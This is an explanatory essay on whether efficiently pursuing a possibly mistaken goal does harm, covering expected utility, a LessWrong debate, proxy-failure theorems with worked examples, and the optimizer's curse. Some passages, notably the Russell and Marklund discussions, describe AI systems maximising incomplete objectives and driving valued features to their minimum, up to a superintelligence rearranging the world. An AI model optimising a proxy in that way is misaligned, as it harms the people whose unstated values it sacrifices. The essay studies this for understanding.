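# Whether pursuing a goal efficiently can do harm when the goal may be mistaken

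## The argument and the terms it uses

Instrumental rationality means choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. For example, a traveller who wants to catch the 8:15 train and knows from experience that he oversleeps is instrumentally rational if he sets an alarm for seven, but not if he sets no alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) treats it as a presumably indispensable part of practical rationality. Philosophers who hold what the entry calls the "Humean" thesis, after David Hume, think it is the only part. On their view, we can use reason to criticise how people pursue their ends, but it gives us no separate grounds for criticising the ends themselves.

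Instrumental rationality is the efficient pursuit of one's goals. Getting better at it brings a person more of what they want, but what they want at a given moment may be a poor stand-in for what they value. The goal may omit something, overrate something, or belong to a phase of life that will end. Pursuing it more efficiently then takes the person faster and further in a direction that does no good. People disagree about whether this really happens, and about whether it counts against instrumental rationality itself or only against doing it badly.

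### Means, ends and utility

In everyday speech a means is often a tool, but philosophers usually have actions in mind, and an action can serve an end in several ways. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up. Playing one bar of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference meets a condition for attending it, and a vaccination prevents an illness that could have spoiled the school year. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adds that a means needs only some chance of helping. An end, or goal, is whatever the agent is trying to bring about, which may differ from what the agent would do well to bring about.

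Some goals serve larger ones, and that alone means that achieving a smaller goal very well can ruin the larger one. The same entry borrows an example from Ryan Millsap about a man called Kenny, who needs a cake and some bread for a display on Marie Antoinette. To make the display, he must bake a loaf. If he bakes a giant loaf, he achieves that smaller goal very well but uses up all the flour, so he can't make the cake and the display is ruined.

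Decision theory replaces the single end with a scale. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are better or that the agent prefers. When the agent does not know which outcome an act will have, the agent can compare acts by their expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

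Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is that outcome's utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the rule of maximising this quantity as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though one with several challengers.

A companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, introduces expected utility with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. To use invented numbers, suppose a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10 to her, a dry walk carrying it is worth 6, and a soaking is worth 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives her 6 whatever the weather, so she leaves it. Now suppose she is recovering from pneumonia and didn't consider that when she chose these values. Given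 her illness, a soaking is worth −10, so leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and she should have taken it. Her arithmetic and the forecast were right, but she assigned the wrong value to a soaking.

The corrected numbers come closer to her true utility, meaning a utility function that reflects everything the agent values, whether or not anyone can write it down. Writers differ over whether "utility" alone already means this. Some discussions confine it to material goods. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that people also care about politeness, safety, fairness, predictability and feelings of excitement or regret, and he reports that philosophers take an agent's utility function to represent everything the agent ultimately cares about. A utility function in this sense includes everything that matters to the agent by definition, whereas the numbers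 in a walker's head as she goes out of the door may omit some of it.

A proxy is a simpler goal or measure that someone pursues in place of true utility. A daily step count is a proxy for health. People have good reason to use it, because a phone can count steps and no device can measure overall health. Going from 2,000 steps a day to 8,000 will do most sedentary people good. But suppose a walker enjoys watching the number rise and aims for 30,000. To reach it, she gives up swimming, sleeps an hour less and keeps walking on a sore shin, so her health gets worse even as her step count rises.

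The number of papers a scientist publishes is a fair guide to good research as long as nobody is trying very hard to raise it. Once jobs depend on the number, a scientist can raise it by splitting one study into three papers and dropping a question that would have taken six years to answer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target.

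Optimisation pressure is how hard, or how widely, an agent searches for options that score well on its goal. Proxy failure occurs when true utility falls as the agent pushes the proxy higher. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* attributes proxy failure in governance, social systems, evolution and artificial intelligence to a single mechanism. When pursuing a goal depends on optimising an imperfect proxy in a complex system, a pressure arises that drives the proxy away from the goal.

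### Three ways for a goal to be mistaken

The simplest mistake is to leave out unmentioned features, which are features that true utility depends on but the proxy doesn't include. The step count, for example, doesn't measure sleep or the condition of the shins. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* sets out conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm, and the theorem on omitted values formalises this kind of mistake.

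A goal can also include everything that matters but get the amounts wrong. A family choosing among forty houses may care only about light, noise, schools and the journey to work, and score every house on all four. But the scores are guesses made after a twenty-minute visit, so the house with the highest total has a good chance of being one the family scored too generously.

An agent may also pursue a goal that he will later disown. For example, a man might spend his twenties saving to open a restaurant, then find at thirty-five, with the restaurant open, that he would rather spend his evenings at home. His goal may have been complete and accurate by his own standards when he formed it. It is less clear that this goal was a mistake, since the younger man did want the restaurant and there is no obvious reason to favour the older man's judgment over his. In a discussion of the post *Rationality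 is not systematized winning* on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, a contributor proposes describing instrumental rationality as "regret minimization" and remarks that nobody regrets wasting their twenties until their thirties. On that description, the older man's judgment already matters when the younger man chooses his goal.

The distinction matters because different mistakes need different remedies. The family can improve its scores by going back to the house on a wet weekday evening. The walker with the step counter would learn nothing about her shin by measuring her steps more precisely. The man saving for his restaurant could have examined his wishes honestly at twenty-five and found no sign of trouble.

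A false belief about means is different from a mistaken goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a drinker who wants a gin and tonic and mixes it from a bottle that actually holds petrol. Her goal is not at fault. The encyclopedia's example of a smoker is closer to a case of a mistaken goal. His strongest desire is for health, but out of habit he intends to smoke, and he lights a cigarette because that is the only way to do it. His act fits his intention but conflicts with his desires as a whole. The entry calls this fit a local kind of coherence, which is compatible with overall incoherence.

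The encyclopedia also gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. Calling his goal mistaken may require a standard of value independent of what he wants, and philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists. The worry about efficient pursuit concerns people who do badly by their own values, so it does not depend on the answer.

### The violinist

A writer using the name HungryTurtle posted a short, fairly informal version of the worry on LessWrong in 2012, and discussion under the post had begun by 7 March. Knowing how people on the site talked about rationality helps explain HungryTurtle's objection.

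In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky defined instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". He sometimes called this "winning", but he did not mean winning at other people's expense, since a person's values include everything they care about, including other people. In *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), he explained that the slogan "Rationalists should win" came out of Newcomb's Problem, in which a being that predicts choices with 99% accuracy sets out two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. According to Yudkowsky, the dominant view among philosophers and decision theorists was that the player should take both boxes, because the choice can no longer affect what is in them. People who reason this way nearly always go home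 with only $1,000, and Yudkowsky wanted the slogan to stop them from consoling themselves that they had at least been reasonable.

The slogan was a test of methods, by which a way of thinking that predictably loses should not be called rational. In December 2023 Yudkowsky clarified that how much a person is currently winning is a check on how rational that person can claim to have been. This check assumes that the person is counting the right things as wins. A commenter on the 2009 post had already written that winning depends on choosing the right target, and that people sometimes find out a target was wrong only after hitting it.

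In *Rationally Irrational*, HungryTurtle (2012) accepts that rationality is a tool for accuracy, that accuracy gets a person the desired result, and that getting the desired result is winning. HungryTurtle then asks whether a person could ever have reason to want to lose. One reason given is moderation. As people become more accurate, they reach their goals faster and move faster along whatever course they have already set. The pleasure of winning may then keep them from asking, "Is this a game I should be playing?" HungryTurtle's example is someone who has played the violin since early childhood, plays it well, and is moving quickly toward a conservatory, but has never asked whether becoming a violinist would benefit her life most. Neither skill at something nor confidence about it proves that a person should be doing it.

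The example does not specify what is wrong with the violinist's goal. It may leave out friendships, or she may imagine concert life as better than it is. In later comments, HungryTurtle leans towards a third possibility, that she will stop wanting it. At twelve HungryTurtle wanted to be the strongest person in the world, and at eighteen a world-famous comedian. Pursuing either goal by the most efficient methods would have required extreme commitment to something that turned out to be the wrong thing to want. HungryTurtle thought that people are bad at giving up on things that are going badly, and will stay in a relationship because they cannot bear to have wasted the years they have already put into it. Careful, methodical pursuit of a goal also uses a lot of resources, even when nothing goes wrong.

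Put together, the post and the comments give an argument like this:

1. Skill at reaching goals moves a person faster along the course already chosen.
2. Speed and the pleasure of success can crowd out the question whether the goal is worth pursuing.
3. What people want changes over their lives, so a current goal may not be one they will stand by.
4. Pursuing a goal by the most effective means uses up a great deal of time and other resources.
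5. Therefore people should limit how thoroughly they pursue any current goal.

HungryTurtle called the resulting policy "rationally irrational". A person decides rationally which goals matter, and so pursues the minor ones by methods that are not the most effective. A footballer who has decided that winning a friendly match is worth only limited effort will look sloppy to an expert watching the match who doesn't know about that decision.

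Premises 3 and 4 alone support a conclusion of this sort within ordinary expected utility theory. Suppose a student will get 12√h units of value from practising h hours a week if she stays a musician and nothing if she quits, and she gives up 1 unit of other good things for each hour. If she is certain to stay, her best choice is 36 hours a week. With a one-in-three chance of quitting it is 16 hours, and at even odds it is 9. The exact figures depend on the square root, but a goal that may not last deserves less effort whenever practice has diminishing returns (each further hour adds less than the one before). A student who maximises expected utility will therefore hold back, and it is rational for her to do so.

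But she has to estimate her chance of quitting before she can do the calculation. Premise 2, that a student who is doing well tends not to ask, is the most interesting premise in the argument and also the least secure, because HungryTurtle supports it with an example and a reference to Wile E. Coyote running off a cliff. A commenter in the same thread reported the opposite experience, saying that practising the site's techniques had made her better at working out what she and other people really wanted. Each account is one person's anecdote, so neither is strong evidence.

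### What the commenters answered

Most people who replied thought HungryTurtle had misdescribed the problem. In the first reply, Swimmer963 granted that naive use of rational methods by people who do not know their own desires might send them "barreling too fast towards the wrong goal", but argued that winning means accomplishing all of one's goals, with due weight for each. A person who damages something she values more to get something she values less has therefore misused the methods, which would show the mistake "if you cared to ask". Others said more bluntly that an action that does not help a person reach her goals is not rational, so HungryTurtle had described a failure of rationality.

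Anyone who adds the proviso about asking concedes a good deal to HungryTurtle, whose complaint was that the violinist does not ask, partly because of doing well at the violin. Answering one of the blunter critics, HungryTurtle said that people need a safeguard against overconfidence in their goals. Someone who sees the violinist's situation as a failure of rationality has little apparent reason to object to that, since they would agree with HungryTurtle about the danger and disagree only about what to call it.

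Another reply was that it is sometimes rational not to pursue a goal. One commenter imagined a runner training for a marathon who twists an ankle, hears from a doctor that running on it will cause permanent injury, and stops. Stopping delays the marathon, but it is not irrational. HungryTurtle agreed, but called this the elementary case. The injury and the doctor's warning make it easy to reconsider, and the hard part is reconsidering before any damage shows. The example establishes that a rational agent can drop or suspend a goal, but we can learn little from it about an agent who has had no warning.

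A commenter who thought HungryTurtle was conflating two problems used a map to distinguish them. A traveller with a bad map may end up in Venice instead of Rome, and a better map will fix that, but it won't help the traveller decide whether to be in Rome. The commenter was criticising the post, but the remark also expresses the worry rather well, which is that better means don't help us choose the goal.

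A more constructive answer was that a plan can include exploration. HungryTurtle had suggested leaving one's course now and then to see what else is out there, and a commenter asked why that should be a departure from the plan. A person could spend 90% of the time in the area with the highest known expected value and the other 10% measuring areas with at least a 1% chance of being better. The plan would then account for the person's ignorance about the world. For the violinist, this might mean spending a summer doing something else entirely, which is sound advice. But to apply the rule, she must already have listed the other areas and given each a chance of being better, so it cannot direct her towards something she has never thought of.

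Some of the replies challenged the conclusion itself. One commenter asked how anyone could recognise the situations in which effective pursuit is dangerous, and what they would use to do so if not reason. HungryTurtle had no good answer. The best suggestion was to watch for extremes, and to rely more on instinct after being too deliberate for a while. Another commenter accepted that people's stated goals rarely last and rarely satisfy once achieved, so people may come to regret choices they cannot reverse, but pointed out that every alternative may also carry a risk of regret. This seems right, and it is a reason to reject any blanket limit on effort. A violinist who practises half as much in case she changes her mind may fail the conservatory audition and still want a musical career at thirty.

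The definition of rationality came up repeatedly. One critic said that rationality is by definition the optimal tool for reaching goals, and that there was no use in criticising a definition. Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of argument in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, where he wrote that it is futile to try to settle a problem by announcing what the word "rational" means, because that only raises the question of why anyone should pay attention to the definition.

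The best rejoinder came from a commenter who accepted the definition but denied that it settled the matter. We can always define a utility function to include everything relevant, but when people estimate utility in real life, the commenter wrote, "some things just don't occur to us (at least until later)". Anything can become part of a person's rationality, but only once the person realises that it belongs there. On this view, the useful question is whether the model of rationality someone is using today falls short. The definition is about a complete utility function, but the violinist acts only on the part of hers that has occurred to her so far, as did the walker who forgot about her lungs.

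Two questions remain. The first is whether pursuing a mistaken goal well can leave people worse off by their own values than pursuing it badly would have, and not just short of the best they could have had. The second is whether the reply that utility already includes everything a person values removes this harm for someone who has to choose before knowing everything it includes.

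## What happens to values the goal leaves out

Almost by definition, someone who maximises the wrong thing will nearly always get less of what she values than if she had maximised the right thing. When the goal omits something she values, we can also prove a good deal about when she ends up with less than she started with, or less than if she had pursued the goal half-heartedly.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

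### A model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of what happens to values a goal leaves out. In their version, a person cannot write down everything she wants, so she gives a robot a partial list and the robot changes the world according to that list. Neth observes that the same mathematics applies to other simplified goals, such as a school's goal of raising test scores when it cares about education, and restates the model accordingly.

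A state of the world is a list of n numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as one person's well-being or the amount of beauty there is. Each feature has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so a cost function c gives every state s a cost, and a state is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0 and no feature is below its minimum. Raising any feature while holding the others fixed raises the cost. True utility, u, depends on all n features, while the proxy, û, depends on only some of them and rises whenever one of those rises. All three functions are continuous, so a small enough change in the features makes only a small change in cost or utility.

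Neth defines optimisation as any sequence of feasible states along which the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, whatever route the sequence takes. The model leaves out uncertainty, but Neth points out that the results still hold if we read each number as the expected amount of a feature.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles on a state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. The proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

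1. Suppose the process settles on a state where the proxy is as high as it can feasibly be, but some unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower that feature slightly, without going below the bound. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on this feature.
3. The cost falls, because cost goes up and down with every feature. The new state therefore costs less than the limit allows.
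4. Spend the savings on a feature that the proxy does include. Since cost changes continuously, a small enough increase keeps the state feasible.
5. The proxy is now higher than in step 1, which contradicts the supposition that it was already as high as it could be.

An agent can follow these steps without any aversion to the unmentioned feature, because the feature uses resources that the agent can always use elsewhere.

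The proof does not involve true utility, so it also covers someone who cares only about one thing but pursues another because the two have usually been correlated. If she maximises the second, she drives the first to its minimum. Neth suggests this explains why a correlation between a measure and a value can disappear when the measure is optimised.

### A worked example

Neth illustrates the theorem with a world that has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

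2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of either feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best plan divides resources equally between the two, so 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. Then x and y are each about 3.32, and the state is worth about 6.64.

Now suppose that beauty, y, is hard to measure, so the agent maximises happiness, x, alone. Setting y to zero still uses 1 of the 20 units of resources, since 2⁰ = 1. The other 19 go to happiness, so x reaches about 4.25, which is also the value of the whole state because there is no beauty left.

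An agent who starts at (3, 3) has a state worth 6, so she loses 1.75. What happens on the way depends on the route. On the gentlest one, she gives up beauty only when she can't raise happiness any other way:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first she uses spare resources, and true utility rises with the proxy. Once these run out, she has to trade beauty for happiness, and the trades get steadily worse. At (4, 2), a small gain in happiness requires giving up about four times as much beauty, and by the end it requires giving up nineteen times as much. She accepts every trade because the proxy doesn't include beauty.

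Starting from (2, 2), which is worth 4, the agent ends up slightly better off, at 4.25. But on the gentlest route she first reaches a state worth 6, with happiness raised to 4 and beauty still at 2. If she had stopped there, she would have gained 2 instead of 0.25. So pursuing a mistaken goal thoroughly can leave a person worse off than pursuing it less thoroughly, even when it leaves her better off than not pursuing it at all.

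Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in an example with four features. A company that recommends content to users cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the company instead maximises a proxy that adds up only two of the features, and no feature can go below zero, those two reach about 7.07 each, the other two fall to zero, and true utility is 14.1. The system started with plenty of diversity and well-being, and true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features the proxy included.

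### When the theorem implies harm

Leaving a feature at its minimum is not always bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example without harm. True utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the constraints are that x + y ≤ 5 and neither feature can fall below zero. Maximising the proxy leads to (0, 5), which has a true utility of 10. This is also the best feasible state, because each extra unit of y requires giving up at most one unit of x and is worth twice as much. An agent with the same values who used x as her proxy would end at (5, 0), with a true utility of only 5. The harm depends on which feature the goal omits and whether the gain in the other feature outweighs the loss.

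To get from the theorem to a conclusion about harm, we need a further premise about true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used one that Neth calls Compactness. It says that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that are worth at least that much and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. Here that means the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable.

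Given Compactness, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility below any given level, as long as a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −20 instead of stopping at zero, maximising happiness would raise happiness (x) to about 4.32 and lower true utility to about −15.7. If beauty could fall to −100, the agent would give up another 80 units of it for less than a millionth of a unit of happiness.

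Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace such bad trades to diminishing returns or rising costs. They combine the two in a quantity called sensitivity, which is the extra true utility from a small increase in a feature, divided by the extra cost. At (4, 2), an agent maximising the proxy moves resources from beauty to happiness, which is a mistake because the sensitivity of beauty is four times that of happiness.

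Neth has two objections to Compactness. First, it shows only that the agent would do terribly if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. In the original example they are zero, and the agent who starts at (2, 2) gains a little. Second, Compactness excludes any true utility function with a floor. If no state can be worse than some level, then every state within the cost limit is worth at least that much, and those states stretch to infinity once we ignore the lower bounds. We could replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps every value between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. Maximising happiness from (3, 3) still takes the agent to the same corner, and she still ranks it below where she began, but Compactness now fails. The second objection is more serious, because whether someone harms herself by chasing happiness should not depend on whether there is a limit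 to how bad things could get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy takes every unmentioned feature to its minimum, so it cannot lead to these best states. To make the condition plausible, Neth imagines the features as parties bargaining over fixed resources. The proxy represents only some of them, and it would be surprising if the best settlement gave nothing to the rest.

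Leaving a feature out of the goal can be harmless if increasing that feature would use too many resources. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The first unit of x uses eight times as many resources as the first unit of y and adds half as much utility. The best state has no x, so an agent that ignores x loses nothing.

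Minimal Balance implies only that the agent falls short of the best outcome. Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy must eventually leave her worse off than doing nothing. It holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. In the happiness and beauty example, no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for every starting state worth more than that, including (3, 3), and fails for (2, 2). The condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so people who doubt that value comes in exact amounts can accept it.

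Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it already assumes that nobody should want to be at the minimum. The theorem adds that a maximiser will end up there. Still, a person who knows what she has left out can often check whether the condition holds. The walker with the step counter can ask whether any number of steps would make up for the least sleep she could survive on, and she will presumably answer no. She can't ask this about something she doesn't know she has left out. Neth expects the condition to hold even then, because the world is already somewhat well-rounded and there may be good reasons for the way things are that we haven't noticed.

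Neth also defines two measures of the damage:

Ideal proxy loss = true utility of the best feasible state − true utility where the proxy is highest

Actual proxy loss = true utility at the start − true utility where the proxy is highest

In the example, the ideal loss is about 2.40, the difference between 6.64 and 4.25 before rounding. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). If several states tie for the highest proxy, a cautious agent can calculate her loss using the worst of them. The ideal loss is also the most utility she should give up to find out what she values and maximise that instead. Often she cannot do this however much she gives up, because true utility is too complicated to write down. Neth sees this as a dilemma for anyone applying decision theory.

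### Including everything but getting the weights wrong

A goal that includes everything that matters may still lead to harm, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider proxies that increase with every feature that increases true utility, but trade the features off at the wrong rates. Optimizing such a proxy leads to the frontier, where no feature can rise without another falling. But for any bad state on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads to it.

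One example is a system that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Some goals that reward increases in either one would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The result shows that such proxies can exist, but Cross and colleagues point out that they have not shown them to be likely. In the happiness and beauty example, a moderate error in the weights does little harm. If the agent gives happiness twice its proper weight, she ends at about (3.74, 2.74), worth 6.47, compared with the best possible 6.64. With four times the proper weight, she ends at (4, 2), worth 6, the same as if she had stayed at her starting point of (3, 3). She has to give happiness nineteen times its proper weight before she does as badly as if she had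 left beauty out. The figures depend on the cost function, but they suggest that including a feature with a poor guess at its importance can be much better than omitting it.

### Trade-offs and the long run

In the model, features always conflict because each one uses limited resources. In life, many things people value come together. Someone who walks more usually sleeps better too, and it would take some effort to get the steps without the sleep. The agent in the model can also adjust each feature separately, whereas one human action usually changes several at once. A person with few options may therefore pursue a narrow goal for years without harming anything else. The danger grows with optimisation pressure, since a wider search is more likely to find a way to raise the proxy that harms everything else.

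The LessWrong post *Constructing Goodhart* uses an old story about Soviet nail factories to explore when to expect real trade-offs. Officials judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In the story, extra machines affect the value of the output only by producing more nails, so the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to run. But it is a bad guide to choosing a mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails but also smaller ones.

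Whether pushing a nail factory to make more nails does harm depends on where the factory starts. A factory with a mould chosen at random is as likely to be making giant useless nails as tiny ones. If they are giant, a smaller mould improves both number and size. The post argues that most real systems have already made the improvements nobody objects to, so any further gain in one respect means a loss in another. Pushing for more nails must then worsen their size or strength, though it may still do good for a while if the factory has been too perfectionist to make enough of them.

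This is plausible for a factory where the sales and quality departments monitor each other, but an individual's life often has more slack. Someone who wastes most of his evenings can practise the violin for two hours a day without giving up anything he values. Like the agent who starts at (2, 2), he will gain at first.

The theorem also describes only where the process ends. Neth grants this, and quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before proxies fail. How soon true utility starts to fall depends on the route. On the worst routes it falls at once, because the agent gives up a lot of some unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, for small enough changes, true utility rises with the proxy if the agent never gives up more than it has to and the proxy consists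 of the features with the highest sensitivity at the start. This is one reason why changing the proxy or stopping early might help, but we can't tell from the model how long the good period will last. The violinist has perhaps fifty years of music ahead of her, and we can't tell from the theorem alone whether she will reach the point where more practice harms her. If she does, practising more efficiently will get her there sooner.

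### Why mistakes should hurt more often than they help

Stuart Armstrong's post *The reverse Goodhart problem* raises a puzzle about Goodhart's law. Let V be true utility, and let U be a proxy that matches it in familiar circumstances. Under Goodhart's law, we expect V to lag behind U and eventually fall as someone pushes U up. Define another utility function, V′ = 2U − V. It also matches U in familiar circumstances, but whenever V falls behind U, V′ exceeds U by the same amount. Someone whose values were V′ would do better than she expected by maximising U. The puzzle is why we should expect our values to behave like V rather than V′.

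The happiness and beauty example shows what the second person would be like. As long as beauty stays at 3, x + 3 measures true utility exactly, so let U = x + 3. Since V = x + y, V′ is x − y + 6. All three equal 6 at (3, 3). At the corner that the proxy leads to, U is 7.25, V is 4.25 and V′ is 10.25. V′ describes someone who likes happiness and dislikes beauty, so the loss of all beauty is lucky for her.

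Some commenters thought V′ was a cheat because Armstrong had built it out of the proxy. One compared this to drawing the bull's-eye after taking the shot. People start with values and then look for something measurable that correlates with them, and a proxy chosen that way has no special connection to those values outside familiar circumstances. Armstrong replied that V and V′ are almost equally hard to define and share the same proxy. We must therefore expect harm because of something more specific that we know about human values, not just because they are complex or because we are using a proxy.

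The most useful reply treated Goodhart's law as a default expectation. We shouldn't expect two quantities to go together without a good reason, and their having done so in familiar circumstances isn't reason enough to expect it elsewhere. Strong optimisation leads to unfamiliar circumstances, where the connection breaks and V moves back towards its average. The commenter's example was GDP (the value of what an economy produces) as a proxy for human flourishing. The default does not apply to GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing", since GDP is part of both. It also doesn't clearly apply to a more natural example of Armstrong's, in which someone who cares about total welfare does her best for the worst-off person. If that person's welfare rises without limit, everyone else's must rise too. Another commenter doubted even this example, expecting average welfare to fall once society devoted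 all its efforts to the worst-off.

On this account, harm follows only if V starts out above the average that it drifts back to. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to think it often does, at least in settings where the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth roughly nothing and the present is worth a good deal more. A humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and do little damage. A superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises a random objective will rearrange the world into whatever state scores highest, and that state is unlikely to contain much that people value. The error doesn't have to be biased towards harm, because moving from a good position to an arbitrary extreme is a loss on average. The argument applies best to very capable agents whose goals carry little information about what matters, and much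 less to a person who works too hard for a promotion.

The example also suggests a simpler reason. Someone who disliked beauty would be unlikely to start at (3, 3), because she could already have got rid of the beauty, which would have pleased her and freed resources for happiness. When people have a fair amount of something that takes resources to maintain, it is often because somebody wanted it. A goal that leaves it out is therefore more likely to leave out a good thing than a bad one.

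An agent can still get lucky and do well by pursuing a goal that leaves out something valuable. One commenter suggested an example in which true utility is X² + Y and the proxy is X. If X + Y cannot exceed 5, an agent who starts at X = 1 and Y = 4 has a utility of 5, and putting everything into X raises it to 25. Each unit of X adds more than the one before, so neglecting Y matters relatively less as X grows. A career in music may be similar if half the practice earns much less than half the success, in which case a violinist could do very well by pursuing only her career, even though that goal leaves out most of her life.

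## What happens when the goal is a noisy estimate of value

The family choosing among forty houses has a goal that covers everything it cares about, but it has to estimate how well each house meets that goal. Even if its estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, the top-scoring house will tend to be worse than its score, because overrated houses are more likely to come top. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis.

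### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler began with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and, according to the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, to about 2 with thirty.

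The curse does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that assumes only unbiased estimates:

1. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best.
2. The pick's true value is no higher than the best option's. The pick's estimate therefore exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best option's true value.
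3. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. The gap in step 2 is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate.
4. That error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. So the pick's error averages zero or more.

Errors that all the options share do less damage. If the family sees every house on the same bright afternoon, it may overrate them all for light, but this doesn't change which house scores highest. The curse also weakens when the options differ a lot. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler first reported a disappointment of 0.22, but in 2007 they attributed that number to a mistake in their simulation, so the curse weakens more slowly than their original results suggested.

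Disappointment is greatest when all the options are equally good, but it also matters least then, because the analyst had nothing better to choose. To see the effect of the curse when options differ, suppose true values and errors are drawn independently from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the sum of a value and an error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten scores then averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. Because values and errors vary equally, on average half of that score is true value and half is error, so the top option is worth about 1.09.

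| Options searched | Score of the top option | What it is worth | Worth of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The agent gets only half of what she expected, but she does better each time she extends the search. Extending it still helps when the errors are much larger. If they had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of a high score would be value. The highest-scoring option of 1,000 would score about 10 and be worth about 1, which is still more than the highest-scoring option of 100 would be worth. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, likewise distinguishes the curse, which is the overoptimistic estimate, from the decision, which may be perfectly good.

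An overoptimistic estimate can still make an agent search too long. Going from 100 options to 1,000 raises the top score by 1.04 but the value of the chosen option by only 0.52. If the effort of examining the extra 900 options is equivalent to losing 0.8 in value, the longer search appears to produce a net gain of 0.24 but actually produces a net loss of 0.28. A family that treats its scores as accurate will visit too many houses and pay too much for the one it chooses. Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. The discussion of averaging over candidate goals covers whether this removes the curse.

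### When some estimates are noisier than others

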